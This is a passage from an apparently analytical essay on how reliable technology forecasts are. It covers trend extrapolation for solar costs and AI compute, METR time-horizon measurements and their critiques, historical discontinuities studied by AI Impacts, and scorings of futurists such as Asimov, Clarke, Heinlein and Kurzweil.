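- The forecaster has estimated the trend from only *m* years, so its own variance is σ² ÷ *m*. The mistake repeats every year, which multiplies the variance by *τ*² and gives σ²*τ*² ÷ *m*.

Adding the two gives

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts of the error are equal when *τ* equals *m*. Up to that point, most of the error comes from new shocks, and beyond it, most comes from uncertainty about the trend itself. Forecasts based on seven years of data therefore become much less reliable beyond seven years.

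The model fits how errors grow with time, but actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts. This seems to be mainly because good years tend to follow good years, so shocks add up faster. For σ = 0.2 and *m* = 7, the table shows one standard deviation as the factor by which the forecast could be too high or too low. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within that factor.

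| Years ahead | Simple formula | With squared errors doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 12 |

For a quantity that doubles every two years, a factor of 5.8 is about two and a half doublings, or about five years of growth. Someone who used the trend to forecast when the quantity would reach a certain level could therefore be fairly accurate 20 years in advance, provided that the trend continued.

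The method has also passed a test since publication. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, so the central forecast for 2024 works out at about 27 cents. Actual prices that year were around 10 cents, or 7 cents in 2013 money, well below the central forecast but inside the 95 percent range.

Several features of the study make extrapolation look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slower than predicted. The formula assumes that a trend has no physical limit. Applying the σ for transistors (0.24) to clock speed in 2004 gives a 20-year forecast with a standard deviation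 of about a factor of 7.5, even with squared errors doubled, but the actual error was a factor of 100.

### Extrapolating AI's use of compute

A well-known extrapolation error is to extend the trend in OpenAI's 2018 *AI and Compute*, which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The last system in the series was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. At that rate, the largest run would have used nearly 600,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that GPT-4 used only about a hundred times as much. Epoch AI's later estimate of the trend, from data starting in 2010, is growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling about every five and a half months.

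Most of that growth comes from spending. Chips of a given price improve by only about 40 percent a year, so developers have to buy more of them and run them for longer. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, to about $40 million for GPT-4. After another ten years at that rate, one run would cost about $250 billion. Like Moore's law, the trend could continue for some time, but only as long as the effort behind it keeps growing.

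This trend is also becoming harder for outsiders to track. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems and found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure AI systems' ability instead of their compute. A time horizon is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. The values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which is from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

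| System | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

(METR first measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, before it revised its set of tasks.)

METR's first extrapolation was too slow. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR expected horizons to reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon should have been about 8 hours by November 2026, a fifth of a 40-hour working week. Faisal reports that horizons now double every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, horizons would reach a month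 of work around July 2027 at that rate, and in early 2028 even at the old seven-month rate.

For a trend this fast, a fivefold forecasting error in less than two years is fairly ordinary. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. If the same relationship holds for time horizons, σ should be about 0.9, more than four times the value in the error table. One standard deviation would then be a factor of about 4 after 21 months and about 14 after five years. These estimates are rough, because the relationship comes from cost data and time horizons have grown faster than any of the technologies in that data.

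Other AI extrapolations have missed in both directions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 had forecast that time horizons on these tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes within months. In the AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario's original chart showed that by late 2026 AI would do software tasks that take people months.

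In the model with two S-curves by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, progress flattens after July 2026. The new measurements show no flattening, but METR has added much longer tasks since that forecast, so the new values are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with research. If that is right, AI developers may avoid the problem that Bloom and colleagues found in the chip industry, because AI can do research without the company hiring more people. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and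 other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

### Criticisms of the time-horizon measure

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. That range spans nearly four doublings, which made it impossible to tell whether progress had sped up that winter. By February 2026, METR described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), uses much longer tasks, but its full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure".

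The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29 percent of the tasks because it had no valid measurement. The problem is worst for long tasks. In the set METR introduced in January 2026, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people METR did time were a small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. An error that affected all tasks equally would only shift the whole line, but one that grew with the length of the task would also change the doubling time.

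Changing the set of tasks can have the same effect. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its old and its new tasks. A tenfold increase on the old scale corresponded to about a sixteenfold increase on the new one, with a plausible range of 10 to 25. A doubling time of seven months on the old scale would therefore be less than six months on the new one for the same systems. This accounts for only part of the recent acceleration, because the recent doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter.

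Witkin's main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores them, few punish mistakes, and none involves working with other people or AI systems. METR acknowledges these limits and warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Its timings are for someone like a new hire, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the project. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

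Data from inside AI companies show how large the difference is. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of OpenAI's research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents at OpenAI therefore succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam points out that the difference is even greater if agents must succeed 80 percent of the time, which they did only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that at that success rate, OpenAI's agents improved far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

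The OpenAI figures suggest that Naam is right about reliable work, but that the underlying exponential trend is real. METR assumes that success declines along a standard curve as tasks get longer. If the same curve fits OpenAI's tasks, the length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, it shows how both sides could be right, with AI quickly getting better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on much shorter ones.

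Models are similarly weak at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by rewarding answers that a computer has checked, but they have no such check for a good research idea. Progress could therefore stay exponential on METR's usual tasks but be much slower on tasks whose results nobody can quickly verify.

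### Does a trend in chips say anything about intelligence?

The mathematicians Borwein and Bailey wrote that if Moore's law continued for two or three more decades, typical handheld devices might exceed the human brain in intelligence. This assumes that what machines can do improves in step with their hardware, but doubling the number of transistors does not give a computer a method for translating a sentence or proving a theorem. Forecasters who compare chips with brains to date human-level AI have to make the same assumption.

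Better chips help indirectly by making it cheaper to train larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in training compute reduced a language model's error in predicting text by about 11 percent, across many orders of magnitude. But nobody can predict from a lower error which new abilities a model will have.

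Moore's law also accounts for a small part of the growth in training compute. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, it increases 32-fold in ten years. Training compute growing four to five times a year increases more than a millionfold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in components accounts for about a quarter of that increase. The rest comes from larger budgets, longer training runs and chips designed for AI. AI could keep advancing if Moore's law ended, and might not reach AGI even if the law held for decades.

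A direct comparison of compute with ability would be more useful, but there is too little public data. Costa found only seven systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, and none had open weights. The seven also differ in their data, algorithms and training methods, so a trend line through them cannot show how much of the improvement came from compute.

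## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that progress will continue in steps of roughly the usual size, but occasionally one step is far larger. Passenger liners had gradually become faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A similar jump in AI would leave people little time to prepare. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI, spent several years searching the history of technology for such discontinuities to find out how common they are.

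### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty on the group's website. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each case they investigated, they chose something measurable, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered the record values over time. They then compared each new record with the one before:

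size of jump in years = (progress since the last record ÷ usual progress per year) − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses an invented example to show how it measures a jump. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the time that passed, a sudden return to the trend after a century without progress does not count as a jump.

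A "large" jump equals at least 100 years of earlier progress, and a "moderate" one equals 10 to 100 years. A jump is "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. When the earlier records are few or erratic, the trend is uncertain, so a point far above the best guess is not very surprising.

The most dramatic case is explosives. Gunpowder, which dates from about 800, has roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT. By 1942 the best chemical explosives had nearly twice the power of TNT. That is about two doublings in 1,140 years, or one every 570 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 6,300 years at the old rate. With unrounded figures, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*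 puts the jump at around 7,000 years.

This calculation assumes exponential growth. If power had grown along a straight line, by 1.5 units in 1,140 years, the same jump would equal more than three million years of progress. The exact number therefore means little, but the jump was large on every curve AI Impacts tried, at more than 3,000 years of progress.

### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends, though it elsewhere gives the number as 37. Ten events caused large, robust jumps in these trends.

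| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
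| Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another five events caused robust jumps worth 10 to 100 years. One was the launch of pellets into space in 1957, which put the altitude record 35 years ahead of its trend. A further 48 events seemed to be at least ten years ahead, based on the best guess of the trend, but the trends were too unclear for the researchers to be confident. Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

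Several of the ten achieved little in practice. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable failed after about a month. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. An important technology can also fail to produce a large jump. AI Impacts looked for penicillin's effect on syphilis in the United States and found no jump of even ten years in cases or deaths.

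### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten involved crossing the Atlantic, and Grace thinks a threshold explains at least two of these. Aircraft improved gradually in both speed and range. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could reach 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record liner of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Years of gains in speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until planes could fly about 1,600 miles, and then they all counted at once. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Someone who tracked rockets separately could have predicted this. AI could make similar jumps on measures that count only finished work, if its other improvements don't show up until it is reliable enough to finish a job.

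Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both followed surprises in basic science. Most physicists had not thought nuclear weapons possible until a few years before 1945. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but the new ceramic superconducted at over 90. The jump in explosive power was large mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction usually mean a different kind of suddenness. They mean that a single pile of uranium goes quickly from inert to highly reactive as more is added, which could happen even if each new pile were only slightly better than the last.

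Jumps were also much more common in what AI Impacts calls product features, desirable characteristics of a product other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Counting uncertain jumps, the 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. One explanation is that when few people are trying to improve something, a single ambitious engineer can beat the previous record by a wide margin.

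A jump often marked the start of a new growth rate. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose about fourteen times as fast as before. But faster growth did not always last. Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids in the century after Djoser's, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Grace calls the overall pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

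### Why a third of trends is not a base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. People suggested these cases because they looked sudden, so the sample is heavily skewed towards jumps, and the figure should not be read as the chance of one in AI. AI Impacts describes it as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar trends. It is loose because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps at other times. Even in this sample, 18 trends had no jump of ten years or more, including the only two AI trends in the study, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition.

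The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably were not thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the 50, or 24 percent, as having "big" jumps. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 of the 50, so he estimated that roughly 10 percent of technologies have a large and robust jump at some point. The big jumps came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it was older, so he estimated that a technology that has one has about a 1 percent chance of it in any given year.

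A researcher from AI Impacts objected that Sempere's categories varied too much in breadth. Robotics contains many technologies, any of which could jump, while condoms are a single product. Sempere then sorted his list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24 percent of each group, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad one. The researcher also noted that AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made big jumps, and had confirmed big jumps in three. Applying that rate to all 12 of Sempere's plausible cases gives about 5 in 50, close to his own estimate. But seven is a very small sample, and AI Impacts had picked those cases because they looked sudden.

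Sempere's sample also has a selection effect, because histories of technology list inventions that became important and leave out those that improved slowly and stayed unimportant. This probably makes jumps look more common than they are. He made his judgments quickly, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

For AI, Sempere put the chance of ever having a large and robust jump at 30 percent rather than 10, and the yearly chance of a jump, if AI has one at all, at 2 percent rather than 1. Together these changes raise the chance of a jump in a given decade from about 1 percent to 5.5 percent. He admitted that he had not made these adjustments in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, although its gains fit the existing trend.

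### A jump in one measure can be smooth in another

Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but they were not clearly an improvement in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 prices, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to produce for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading the development cost over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of the 1946 tests raises the figure for atomic bombs to $111,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

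The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for a short message, which had taken more than a week by ship, but the ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of measure. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in ship size. But the largest British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

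Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements and usually find them. AI Impacts found no jumps in the three trends that measured overall value for money, but this is weak support, since value is hard to measure and the researchers could easily have missed a jump. Grace notes that nuclear weapons may be an exception. One plane could deliver an atomic bomb, while the equivalent in ordinary bombs needed many planes and crews, so the cost of destroying a city may have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

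A critic of Sempere's study thought this made the distinction nearly useless for judging the risks of AI. With enough hindsight, a researcher can almost always find some quantity that rose smoothly, as the number of COVID-19 cases did. The critic would rather ask whether the change was sudden for those who had to respond to it. European ships improved over centuries, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs. A smooth trend gives warning only if somebody is watching it and understands what it implies.

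### An AI benchmark that leapt in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent, as R&D World reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8 percent on the official setup, according to The Decoder. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do.

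Astra's gain was less dramatic on the broader Intelligence Index, which combines many tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra scored 53 points, six more than Sol but level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so it did not raise the record. It improved a great deal on some of the tests, going from 40 to 59 percent on one for work in a computer terminal, but it did worse than Sol on one that covers tasks from 44 occupations.

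Part of the explanation is that benchmark scores typically follow an S-curve as a model's general ability rises, as Epoch AI has found. A moderate improvement in ability can therefore produce a leap in the score on the steep middle part of the curve. This is clearer in the odds of success than in percentages. Going from 0.5 to 7.8 percent multiplies the odds by 17, and going from 7.8 to 62.7 percent multiplies them by 20. By this measure, the leap in September was only slightly bigger than the previous gain, which few people noticed. The comparison is approximate because ARC-AGI-3 also gives credit for using fewer moves.

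Astra's score also depended on the test setup. It rose to 99.9 percent when ARC Prize let Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for relying on this higher figure when it declared the start of the AGI era.

AI Impacts' formula gives a surprisingly small jump for Astra. From March to July the score rose by about 2 percentage points a month. At that rate, the next 55 points would have taken a little over two years. They took two months, which puts Astra about two years ahead of the trend. Using the odds instead of the score puts it less than two months ahead. Neither figure is close to ten years, and a trend based on two data points is far from robust.

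But a threshold of ten years is too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. On the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-year jump would be 28 points. That is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump. A ten-year jump would be 140 points.

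In the same index, a jump was followed by faster growth. Before September 2024, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Then OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason step by step, beat a record set less than three months earlier by 6.6 points, which put it about ten months ahead of the trend. The record has since risen more than twice as fast as before, and this faster growth has added far more to the index than the jump did.

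## How often were past futurists right?

In late 1953 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published a story in which nobody ever manages to climb Mount Everest. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top seven months earlier, as Big Issue recounts. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. These two examples don't show how good a forecaster Asimov was. Muehlhauser (2019), a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on such anecdotes. Both people who think it is possible and people who think it is hopeless list a few past predictions that support their view.

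A long list of successes is weak evidence that a futurist was usually right. The programmer Dan Luu, who has graded several futurists, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right still has 20 successes to cite. To find out how often a futurist was right, researchers have to collect the predictions without regard to how they turned out and count the failures as well as the successes.

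### Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was one of the most respected works of professional futurism. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation before he co-founded the Hudson Institute and turned to long-range forecasting. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

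*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright tested the list of forecasts in 2002. Albright recruited eight experts, who independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 not yet, 4 wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast that six experts rated 2 and two rated 3 would average 2.25 and fail. About 45 percent of the forecasts passed.

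The four forecasts with the best ratings were cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. Of the four worst, two were about human hibernation, one was about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and one was about cheap ground-based defense against ballistic missiles. Albright reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in other fields. He thought the computing forecasts had succeeded because they relied on long-running trends already visible in the late 1960s.

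Kahn and Wiener apparently expected to do about twice as well. They wrote that for each innovation, some responsible person could be found who thought it very likely, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the forecasts to come true, or only that they thought most had a good chance. Muehlhauser favors the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 less likely innovations. For these, Kahn and Wiener suggested even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances between 1 in 6 and 5 in 6. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, they must have given each forecast a chance above 5 in 6, or 83 percent. Untrained people are also overconfident, but much less so. When they say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question, they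 tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right. He chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and asked the research firm Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

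Arb's researchers collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. They rated each prediction as right, as wrong, or as ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated its difficulty, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for a prescient idea with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no clear date, so the researchers usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

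In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He excludes ambiguous cases from his accuracy figures, while the last column counts them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Accuracy without ambiguous cases | Accuracy if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
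| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The writers differed much more on difficult predictions, those that Arb rated 4 or 5. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. Clarke did slightly better on his difficult predictions (58 percent right) than on his easier ones (45 percent). That may be luck, or the scorers may have been unable to tell, decades later, which predictions had once seemed difficult.

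Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Another scorer could get somewhat different numbers from the same texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had listed, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb.

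Reviews of larger collections disagree even more. Karnofsky cites two that found overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent, and says such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how challenging the predictions were. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) studied forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them quite accurate, especially for technologies that collect or process information. Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) reviewed many kinds of technology forecasts and found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from.

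### Kurzweil's many scores

People who score past predictions have disagreed most about those of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to improve at an ever-faster rate. His business partner Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had proved correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. That is 86 percent in total, the same figure Kurzweil reached in his own assessment.

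Dissatisfied with the ratings he found online, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports their ratings and those of a separate group recruited through the website Youtopia. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited as evidence for the 86 percent figure.

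| Who scored | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Diamandis | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

The scorers used partly different lists of predictions, but their different rules also led them to judge the same ideas differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would use near-unbreakable encryption, but databases would still record almost everything they did and privacy would remain a major political issue. Armstrong's volunteers judged this the second most accurate of the 105 predictions, with an average rating of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The Wikipedia version combined privacy and encryption in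 one entry with a claim that public places and workplaces would be under constant surveillance. Luu marked the whole entry wrong because such surveillance existed only in some public spaces in some countries.

Splitting a prediction can raise a score in the same way. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one out of two rather than the zero out of one he would get for a single prediction. The same volunteer thought the second half was trivially true, while another commenter defended the split because each half is a separate claim.

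In a third case, Kurzweil predicted that both massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were widely used by then but genetic algorithms were not, so Luu marked the prediction wrong. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* considered it one of his better predictions despite that error, because few people in 1999 would have taken it seriously. An assessor using Armstrong's scale could have compromised by grading it "weakly true".

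The results also depend on how scorers combine their ratings. About 12 percent of the individual ratings for 2019 were "true", but when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Averaging also reduces the number of clear failures, because a single disagreement pulls a score towards the middle. About half of the individual ratings were "false", but only 32 of the 105 averages were 4.5 or more, which rounds to "false". Luu's method therefore leaves two-thirds of the predictions between true and false, and does not show that 97 percent failed.

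Luu also objects that the volunteers could skip predictions, which distorts the totals. This is a serious problem for the 2009 predictions, because most volunteers rated fewer than half of them. It matters much less for the 2019 predictions, where 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every one and leaving out the four with gaps in their answers made almost no difference. The 86 percent figure is far too high by any of these counts.

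### Is the record fine or poor?

Karnofsky considers the overall record "fine". He sees a recurring pattern in which people get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they sometimes state them with great confidence. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He argues that if novelists' casual guesses were right nearly half the time, serious attempts to foresee the long-run effects of AI deserve attention even if they turn out no better.

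Luu considers the record poor and accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Luu counts near misses as misses, while Karnofsky leaves them out of his calculation. Luu also thinks some statements that Arb scored as right were not predictions. One was a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sports, and another said only that something "may well" happen. Others said that an existing trend, such as concern about pollution, would grow.

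Counting all ambiguous cases as wrong lowers the combined accuracy of the three writers from 44 to 37 percent. That is still several times the accuracy Luu found for the futurists on Wikipedia's list. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, got 10 percent right in *Futurewise* (1998). Stricter scoring of ambiguous cases therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. The rest must come from the choice of people, the wording of their predictions and how literally the scorers read them.

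The two also want to use the record differently. A prediction with a 35 percent chance of being right is a poor basis for a plan, but a good reason to prepare if it concerns something dangerous. Karnofsky only needs predictions to be right often enough to justify preparing. But an average over predictions of all kinds does not give the chance that one extraordinary prediction will come true. Heinlein's success rate of 1 in 17 on difficult questions shows how low that chance can be.

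Luu found that the futurists who did badly tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum mechanics, to subjects they understood only superficially. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. Luu points out that the actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the trend was roughly linear. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists, but he gave so much weight to technologies he regarded as "quantum" that he expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020.

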